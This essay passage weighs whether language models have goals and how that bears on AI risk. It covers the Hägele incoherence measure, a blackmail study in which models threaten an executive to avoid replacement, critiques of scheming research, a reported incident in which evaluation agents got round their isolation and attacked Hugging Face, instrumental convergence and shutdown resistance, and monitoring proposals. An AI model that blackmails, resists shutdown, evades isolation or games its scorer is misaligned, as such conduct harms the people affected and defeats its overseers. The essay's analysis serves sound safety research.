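Here "bias" means how far the average answer is from the right one, and "variance" means how much individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", and regard failures where this share is high as more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

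The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about whether a model would accept being switched off. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because models reason longer on hard questions. But when the team compared attempts at the same question, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

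Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the transformers got bigger, they improved faster at heading for the right point on average than at doing so consistently. The researchers concluded that capable models are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

This would help Farrell's argument, but the measure doesn't support that conclusion very well, because its "bias" covers any consistent mistake. A model that always picks C because it has learned a chemical formula incorrectly has an error-incoherence of zero, but we wouldn't say it was pursuing C. High variance is also compatible with a steady goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night.

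The arithmetic causes a further problem. Take a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A, and use squared error, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues tried:

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 70%, C 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| A 70%, B, C and D 10% each | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| A 95%, C 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% |

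In the last row, the model gives the same wrong answer every time it fails, yet 95% of its error counts as incoherent. If a model gives one particular wrong answer a share $p$ of the time and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence on that question is $1-p$. A model that deliberately gave the same false answer once in twenty attempts would therefore look like a "hot mess", so the measure is poor at detecting occasional, deliberate harm. This doesn't explain the finding about longer attempts, because accuracy there stayed about the same.

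Several replies appeared on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM complained that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. One commenter on that post couldn't see how agents might be getting less coherent when the industry was competing to have them work coherently for longer. The table suggests how agents could do both, since the model in the last row makes a sixth as many mistakes as the models above it with 30% errors, yet is more "incoherent" by the paper's measure. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments aren't enough to establish the conclusion. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that incoherence is at least three problems with different remedies.

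Hägele and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to their evidence. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training rewarded anything seriously different from what developers wanted on such tasks. Where training does reward something seriously different, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. Their evidence is therefore mostly about how models err when they have learned roughly the right target, and it offers little information about models that have learned a different one.

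### Blackmail at a fictional company

The blackmail case that Weatherby attributed to science fiction comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues (2025). They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies with access to email. In the best-known scenario, a model called Alex learns from the messages that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. In other scenarios, models leaked company secrets. Models from every developer behaved in similar ways in at least some runs.

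Lynch and colleagues varied the circumstances. In some versions Alex faced replacement, in some the company's plans conflicted with the goal in Alex's instructions, and in some both were true. Either condition alone could be enough to produce blackmail. With neither, most of the models almost never blackmailed anyone, although the emails still revealed the affair. A model that simply tended to make threats whenever it found a secret would have made them in that version too.

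A model that was only continuing a story would behave the same way as one with a goal. Blackmail is the obvious next step in a story where a machine learns its enemy's secret, but not in one where nobody threatens the machine. A better experiment would change which action prevents the replacement. Suppose Alex could keep its job by filing a routine form before noon, and blackmail would achieve nothing. A model following the plot would still blackmail the executive, while a model trying to stay in service would file the form. The scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment* gave the models little choice of this kind, because Lynch and colleagues made harmful behaviour the only way to succeed.

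They also looked at whether Claude Opus 4 believed the story. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The model may have behaved better because it thought somebody was watching. It could equally have recognised a different genre, a story in which an AI passes its safety test. The team didn't control what the model believed, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as models improve, since a system with a harmful goal might be helpful because that serves the goal.

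### Apes, grammar and goats

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on such behaviour with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers had raised her like a child, and they recorded her most impressive moments without checking how often these might occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, whose longest sequence was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Terrace later went through the videos and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

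Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, has repeated some of these mistakes. They argue that researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions and use words like "intention" too freely. Some prompts also push models toward the behavior being tested. In one experiment on whether models would disobey their developers, the models were told to pursue a goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, so a model that then disabled its supervision was arguably following instructions.

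They also warn against treating a model's written reasoning as a record of its motives. When researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question, the models often used it but mentioned it in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time. This weakens the evidence from the models' reasoning in the mathematics test, but not the evidence from the drop in their scores.

In the comparison with apes, however, the simpler explanation still assumes a goal. Terrace's explanation of Nim's signing was that Nim kept making signs until somebody gave him an orange. This denies Nim a language but requires him to have wanted the orange. Similarly, if a model's threats and tricks turned out to be a crude way of getting a high score, that would weaken claims about its sophistication but not obviously claims about its goals. This would probably not trouble Summerfield and colleagues, who think scheming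 is possible in principle and want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) makes a more radical criticism, mainly of *Agentic Misalignment*. Costa argues that by calling a model in a loop "agentic", engineers already assume the agency that researchers later claim to discover. One standard definition of misalignment has the same fault, because it refers to a conflict between the developer's goals and the model's "internal goals". Costa thinks this habit affects the experiments as well as the reports. Anthropic trains Claude to behave as an ideal person would, gives it a name and a job, and then compares it to a trusted employee who turns against the firm.

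This draws on Nietzsche's idea that grammar misleads us into assuming that every deed has a doer, because sentences need subjects. His example was that we say lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. Costa sees no such doer in a language model.

Her point about the experimental set-up is good and fits the suspicion that the models were following a plot. The argument from grammar is less persuasive. Nietzsche meant it to apply to people, so it gives no reason to deny goals to models in particular. The results can also be described without a doer. A blackmail message appeared in most runs of some models when the emails contained a threat of replacement, and almost never when they contained no pressure. The difference still needs an explanation when described this way.

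Adrian de Wynter, a Microsoft researcher, illustrated the complaint about vocabulary by building and training a simple neural network inside the strategy game Age of Empires II (*If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, 2026). A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. The goats make up logic gates, which calculate an output from their inputs. Other goats wait on ice ramps so that the calculations don't get jumbled, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*. Described in suitable jargon, the goats can seem to cooperate and share information.

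According to IBM (2026), de Wynter reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years and found that 57% assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study those traits, 77% concluded that the models have them. IBM takes this to show that researchers find what they assume. That is plausible, but the 77% figure would also be higher if journals preferred positive results or if the models actually had some of the traits. Freire and colleagues attribute the assumption to what they call linguistic pareidolia, in which people see minds in sentences as they see faces in clouds, even when they know that a machine produced the sentences.

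De Wynter says he isn't arguing for or against the traits, and his network would be a weak argument against them. A herd of goats on bridges large enough to run the whole of a modern language model would repair software exactly as well as the original, though far more slowly. If it had a goal in the functional sense, the goal would belong to the whole system and not to any goat. So even if it seems absurd that goats on bridges could want anything, that doesn't show that a language model can't. The small network in the game is easy to tell apart from such a system by checking whether it reaches the same outcome when circumstances change, regardless of how it sounds when described in jargon.

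### The Hugging Face incident

All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, in situations that researchers had invented. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in a report the following month. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

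METR thought the models seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer, the program that marked their attempts, worked, rather than to get the answers to the evaluation.

People who think that models have goals can cite this attack as strong evidence. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company, so the attack is hard to attribute to the developers' intentions. The agents found a way around their isolation and worked together for a purpose beyond the text they were producing. Knowing how a scorer works is useful mostly to someone who wants a good score, which suggests that the agents sought this knowledge in order to score well. They also attacked a real company, Hugging Face, whereas the executive in the emails was fictional.

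Farrell could read the same facts as a systemic tendency. Reinforcement learning had made the agents more likely to do whatever raises a score, the evaluation required hacking, and each agent's messages became part of the text that other agents continued. An idea that a few agents produced by chance could spread through hundreds of them, much as a polite word for women spread through medieval German. The attack as a whole would then not need a planner, just as the change in *Weib* did not. About 500 agents did not take part, which fits a tendency better than a single will.

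But the men in Keller's invisible-hand explanation had aims of their own. Likewise, if each agent was trying to find out how its work would be marked, the attack could be a systemic tendency and the agents could still have goals.

METR's inference about motives also needs some caution, because the agents' own words can mislead, as Summerfield and colleagues describe. A controlled repeat in a sealed copy of the same systems could test the inference. A full explanation of the marking at the start should make most of the agents lose interest in the attack if they were after the scorer, but should make little difference if they were after the answers. If they were merely acting out a story about hackers, they might well continue the attack even when given both the explanation and the answers.

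## Risk: what follows if the harm comes from tendencies or from goals

According to premise 5, language models can cause the harm people fear only if they have goals. How reassuring this is depends on the kind of goal required. Whether models can mean or feel anything matters a great deal if a machine has to want something to be dangerous, but much less if it only has to keep adjusting its behaviour to reach an outcome. If a system with no goals could do comparable damage, premise 5 is false.

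### The chess robot

The classic argument for the fear comes from *The basic AI drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. It would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anybody's safety. He thought nobody would have to program this behaviour, because it follows from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems".

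A chess robot that is switched off wins no games, so a robot that does whatever wins the most games will try to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to his friends. Similarly, the robot has reason to get a faster processor and to stop anyone who wants to change its goal to draughts, since it would then win fewer chess games.

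In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general argument with two parts. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could plan brilliantly and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

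If both are true, a sand-counting machine has a reason to acquire all the resources it can, and people are using some of those resources and might interfere with the counting. A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. A machine that had to make only 32 paperclips could keep checking forever that there were 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued to do so.

How strong such reasons are depends on the details. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 3,000 more games if nobody switches it off. It has a 1% chance of blocking the switch, and would have to give up one win to try. The attempt is worth 30 wins on average, so the robot tries. If its designers have also made it value obedience as much as 50 wins, it leaves the switch alone, because 30 is less than the 51 it would give up. But if it finds a method that works 2% of the time, the attempt is worth 60 wins and the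 robot tries again. Bostrom similarly warns that machines that cooperate with people only because this serves their goals will stop when it no longer does. But a robot whose only goal is to win this afternoon's game has no reason to prevent a shutdown tonight.

### What kind of goal the argument needs

These calculations don't depend on the robot's feelings. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and says he doesn't care what the goal is or how the system works inside. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows that a machine could have this skill even if nothing in it resembled human beliefs and desires.

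A goal in the functional sense can therefore be enough for the argument to apply, but not every such goal is. A thermostat has one and does nothing to stop people from unplugging it, because it registers only the temperature. The argument applies to systems that keep reaching an outcome when conditions change, including when someone tries to stop them. They must also be able to predict or at least notice the attempt, and do something about it.

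The classic argument would therefore be unaffected if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right that a model's words mean nothing, or if no machine were ever conscious. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grant that AI has no desires of its own, according to *Computers Don't Want* (2025). They hold that one can still reason about advanced AI as though it had them.

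Omohundro confuses matters slightly by calling the robot's reasons "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He observes that most adults have good reason to fill in a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. These tendencies also differ from the one that made *Weib* derogatory, since the robot resists being switched off only because doing so serves its goal.

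### From a reason to a catastrophe

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence may show that many agents have some reason to avoid shutdown, but that this doesn't establish that they will act on that reason or that catastrophe would follow. Similarly, nearly everyone has a reason to get more money, but very few people rob banks. To conclude that humanity is in danger, one also has to show that agents will be in situations where avoiding shutdown leads to catastrophe, and that they will choose to avoid it in those situations.

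Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined the leading attempts to prove something stronger, including theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and concluded that none of them establishes enough. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a little more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A chess robot might gain more from a faster processor than from a bank account, while a robot that buys paintings would prefer the account. This is less of a problem when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal. The thesis therefore predicts most in the case that frightens people, but this doesn't make that case likely.

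Another criticism applies only to the claim that agents will protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. Someone who has stopped wanting to be a concert pianist isn't irrational for skipping practice. This seems right, but the argument is less clearly right about a chess robot that learns on Monday that its owner will change its goal on Tuesday. On Monday its goal is still to win at chess, and preventing the change would lead to more wins.

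*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that even if most plans for achieving some difficult goal involve seizing resources, this doesn't tell us which plan a particular AI will pick. An AI that picked at random from all the plans that work might well pick a terrible one, but an AI that picks the sort of plan a sensible person would suggest probably won't. Language models learned to plan from text that people wrote.

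### Machines that learned from people

Several writers think this makes the classic argument a poor fit for language models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a model learns human values together with human knowledge, because the text it imitates contains both. It therefore chooses intermediate steps that seem plausible to it, not just any steps that would lead to the final goal. Asked how to make more paperclips, it might suggest adding a night shift, but it is unlikely to suggest melting down the staff canteen for its steel.

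The paper concludes that orthogonality does not apply to language models. This does not refute Bostrom's thesis, which concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. He mentions that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. The evidence from language models does count against a stronger claim that *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) attributes to the classic arguments, namely that we should treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave room for people. Language models are trained on most of what people have written, so any goals they have are not a random draw.

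AI Frontiers also argues that this comfort may not last, because rewarding reasoning models for right answers doesn't require them to get there by human steps. Programs that learned board games in a similar way found strategies that no human player would have chosen. In the earlier example, a reward raised an answer's probability from 1% to 60%, and a reward could do the same for a step that only one person in a hundred would take. Resembling people doesn't guarantee safety either, since, as AI Frontiers notes, human beings endanger humanity all the time.

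### Whether understanding changes a goal

Saussure's theory of meaning suggests a more ambitious objection to the orthogonality thesis, and some of Bostrom's critics have made it. A machine with a goal must represent the goal somehow, if only to tell success from failure. The representation is a sign, and a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. When the machine learns more, those relations change, and so does the goal. Intelligence and goals therefore can't vary independently.

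The critics' example is a program that learns to fetch yellow cheese in a maze on a screen. The program understands its goal in terms of shapes and colours. A far more intelligent successor would understand that the maze belongs to a game, that the cheese is a digital image and that it could get the cheese by writing a game of its own. They argue that its goal would then have changed. They add that a machine living among people would learn human language, in which words such as "should" already have human values attached, so its goals would probably be related to ours, with some exceptions.

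One reply is that both programs still have the same goal, which is to get the cheese. The second has a richer concept of cheese and more ways of getting it, but for anyone in its way the goal is the same. Saussure's example supports this reply. *Mouton* and "mutton" have different values, yet a French diner and an English one can want the same dinner. If two people can want the same thing despite such a difference in value, then a program can also learn more about cheese without its goal changing.

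Sometimes it does make a difference. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studied what happens when an agent replaces its picture of the world with a better one in which its goal isn't well defined. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had built a machine to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release. Once the machine learned that there was no phlogiston, it would have to stop, collect something else or do something nobody had foreseen. Bostrom anticipated such cases in a footnote, suggesting that an agent might translate its old goal into the terms of its new picture.

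The critics are right that understanding can change a goal, but this is weak protection against harm. They don't say in which direction goals will change, only that machines of similar intelligence in similar surroundings will tend to have similar goals. A machine whose goal shifts as it learns could be harder to control than one whose goal is always to get cheese.

### Boudry on what AI wants

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goals" misleads people because it is used for both evolved creatures and digital systems. In his view, animals have drives that they can't bargain away, that persist from one situation to the next and that come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, while machines have only narrow targets that depend on the context. He writes that machines will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything.

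Dan Hendrycks fears that competition between companies already exposes AI to something like natural selection. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry summarises an earlier reply that he and his colleague Simon Friederich gave. Developers decide which systems get to "reproduce" and choose friendly and obedient ones, so the process looks more like dog breeding than natural selection. Boudry does think that evolution in the wild could eventually produce machines with selfish drives, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

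This is a good reason not to expect machines to be jealous or to enjoy dominating people. But Bostrom said much the same in 2012, when he warned against assuming that an artificial mind would care about food, status or its own survival. Even without a survival instinct, the chess robot protects itself because it can't win games otherwise. Boudry's distinction between two kinds of goal doesn't remove that reason.

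His treatment of deception has a similar weakness. He says that in biology a deceiver gains something from the deception. A moth knows nothing about the false eyes on its wings, but they make its genes more likely to survive. A language model in use has nothing to gain, so it produces only the appearance of deception. Yet a program that researchers were training to grasp a ball learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, which made the people judging it think it had grasped the ball. They were wrong whether or not this was real deception. Boudry concedes that the appearance can be worrying enough.

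He is more persuasive about how long AI systems last. Following the engineer Eric Drexler, he points out that many products combine dozens of specialised models that a program starts for one job and then shuts down. A system whose goal ends with the job has little reason to keep itself running afterwards. One reader of his essay replied that agents had recently gone from answering questions to pursuing goals for about an hour, that this period kept doubling, and that the system behind the Hugging Face attack had run for longer. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* goes further and treats the connection between long tasks and wanting as almost a tautology. A system that can finish a very long project has to keep finding ways round whatever stops it, and at some point that begins to look like wanting. Such a system won't necessarily treat its own operators as an obstacle,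 but "it will just sit there" describes a chatbot better than an agent with a month's work to do.

### Language agents and the factor of ten

Some philosophers accept that AI systems will have goals and argue that language makes those goals safer. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, discusses systems that run a language model in a loop and keep their goals, beliefs and plans in files of ordinary English. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their argument doesn't depend on whether Sam really has beliefs and desires.

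They compare language agents with programs that learn goals from rewards alone. Researchers once tried to teach a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it turned the red brick upside down instead. A language agent can be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and it knows what people mean. Another program, trained where there were many chests and few keys, kept collecting keys when there were far more keys than chests. A language agent would understand that spare keys are useless. Anyone can also read a language agent's plans and stop it if they look dangerous.

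To estimate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from figures that Joseph Carlsmith gave in 2021. Carlsmith divided the path from AGI to catastrophe into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the ones before it. They lower the first three probabilities, by a lot in one example and by less in the other:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
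| Building AGI that won't seek power is much harder than building AGI that might | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

They conclude that the risk should fall by about a factor of ten, but the first example divides it by 200 and the second by about five.

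A bigger problem is that all three reductions depend on the same assumption, that the English in the agent's files is what guides its behaviour. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this is true and the risk is 0.05%, and a 50% chance that it is false and the risk stays at 10%. The overall risk is then about 5%, so the three reductions together only halve it. A tenfold reduction would require being about 90% sure of the assumption.

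Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider several reasons to doubt it, including that the underlying language model might develop its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. They answer that nobody tells the model it is part of an agent, and that it could save a plan only in files that people can read. This described early language agents reasonably well, but developers now train models in agent loops, with tools, and often say in the prompt what the model is and what it can do. Even without such training or prompts, a model that receives a list of its own failed attempts could probably guess that it is part of an agent.

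They also discuss experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues, in which models gave false explanations for answers that a biased prompt had caused. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4. But in the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed, models usually failed to mention the hints they had used, which suggests that the problem persisted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages that investigators could read, but only after the attack.

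Another difficulty is that an agent may face situations that no human text describes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent running a mining submarine, out of contact with its owners, that discovers intelligent creatures living where it is digging. They admit that it might keep digging, but suspect that a human captain might too. They also foresaw that programs trained by rewards might outperform language agents, which would encourage companies to invest in reward training. Companies have largely avoided choosing between the two by using rewards to train the models inside language agents. This brings back some of the trouble with the Lego, because rewards have now shaped the network that receives the English instruction.

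Goldstein is more pessimistic elsewhere. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend the claims that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones and that instrumental convergence will lead them to seek power. The two positions are compatible because a smaller risk may still be large.

### Harm that nobody aims at

"A virus may not 'want' to kill you," Boudry writes, but it can still do plenty of damage. The same is true of floods and bank runs, so harm in general does not require goals. Premise 5 is about the particular harm that people fear from AI.

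Farrell expects language models to change society a great deal. In *Science* in 2025, he, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans called them social as well as cultural technologies. Farrell explained why in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Like markets and bureaucracies, the models produce simplified versions of something too complicated for anyone to grasp. A price reduces everything that farmers and drinkers know about coffee to a single number. A government form reduces a family to the details it has boxes for. Language models summarise the formulas and stereotypes in human writing, and Farrell notes that they may distort what they pass on.

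Farrell and Shalizi had made the comparison more vividly in *The Economist* in 2023. Some AI researchers picture a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that rebelled against its makers. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, namely markets and bureaucracies. These are vast, impersonal and indifferent to individuals, and people have partly learned to manage them.

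Their point is meant to reassure people, but markets and bureaucracies have also caused terrible harm. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants exported grain because buyers elsewhere could pay more, and none of them had to want anyone to starve. If language models belong with markets, they could do harm on that scale without having goals. They could also do less visible harm. Resnik's argument implies that models will carry the prejudices of their training text, and a prejudice in a model that thousands of employers use affects more job applicants than a single manager's prejudice does.

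Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a larger version of such harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, companies that keep their staff will lose out to companies that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, citizens who want their government to regulate AI companies may have to rely on news that AI writes. People might permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take it.

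This would be a systemic tendency, like the decline of *Weib*. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require the AI systems to have goals, though systems that pursued profit with great skill would presumably speed up the process.

Nobody has tested this account, and it would be hard to test. It assumes that AI will eventually do almost everything more cheaply than people can, and that people won't use their power to protect themselves while they still have it. Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do no paid work, yet many governments treat them generously, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only while governments depend on the people who cast them. Several governments funded mainly by oil, for example, pay their citizens well but give them very little political say.

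Premise 5 is true if people fear a machine that turns against its makers, because turning against someone implies a goal. It is false if they fear that humanity will permanently lose control, since that could happen in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Many of the people Farrell criticises care more about the outcome than how it happens.

### AI without goals

If goals are the danger, one solution is to build AI that has none. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed this with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a confidence estimate for each answer. The system would not act in the world or try to please anybody. Researchers could use it to study diseases or to check other AI systems. When an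 agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a program would block the action if that probability was too high.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that such a system would stay free of goals, because goal-directed behaviour might emerge unexpectedly as developers make question-answering systems more capable. Predictions can also affect what they predict, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads the bank's customers to withdraw their money. A system that learned to make its forecasts come true would have acquired a goal. The design is meant to prevent this by never rewarding the system for what happens after it answers.

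Preventing people from adding a goal themselves is harder. A short program could list a hundred possible actions, ask the Scientist AI which is most likely to make the program's owner rich, carry out that action and start again. The loop would have a goal even though the Scientist AI would still have none. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on controlling how people use the system as well as how developers train it. The proposal would also do little about gradual disempowerment, because a company can replace its analysts with a machine that only answers questions.

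### Which remedy fits which cause

Someone who blames a tendency will look for different warning signs from someone who blames a goal, and will try to fix different things:

| Diagnosis | What would predict the harm | What would reduce it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency | The training text, the incentives around the system and the number of people who rely on it | Better data, different incentives, rules for whole industries | The people who build, use and regulate the system, often with no single culprit |
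| Functional goal | The outcome the system pursues and the means within its reach | Changing what training rewards, limiting what the system can do, testing it in altered circumstances | Its developers and operators |
| Full goal | What the system cares about and how it expects people to treat it | The same measures, and attention to its own interests | Its developers and operators, and perhaps the system itself |

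Keshet would reject the last entry, since on his account a transformer can't regard an action as its own. The remedies don't divide quite as neatly as the rows. AI Frontiers proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that they have more to gain from cooperating than from fighting. This could work with anything that responds to incentives, as it does with companies. Whether a machine cares about anything affects only whether people would *owe* it such rights.

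Mixing up the first two rows is the more practical danger. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to manage its waiting list. An inspector later finds that the model has removed several hundred patients who are still ill, most of whom speak little English.

The model may have learned a tendency from the hospital's records. For years the clerks removed anyone who didn't answer a letter, including patients who couldn't read it. If so, the hospital should translate its letters and correct the records.

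But perhaps the developers rewarded the model for shortening the list, and it found that some patients were easier to remove than others. If the hospital now translates its letters, those patients will answer them, but the model may then offer them appointments at six in the morning in a town forty miles away and remove them when they decline. Fewer letters would go unanswered, but the model would still be removing these patients. To solve the problem, the hospital would have to stop rewarding short lists and take away the model's power to remove people. The opposite mistake wastes time too. If the model was only copying the clerks, the hospital could change the model's rewards and search its reasoning for a hidden plan, and the patients would still be getting letters they couldn't read.

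The inspector can test whether the model has a habit or a goal by changing what removal achieves. The hospital could keep counting removed patients as waiting, and tell the model that removing them no longer shortens the list. A model with the clerks' habit would still remove people who didn't reply, while a model trying to shorten the list would stop or try something else. Neither result would show whether the model cares how long the list is, but protecting patients doesn't depend on knowing that.
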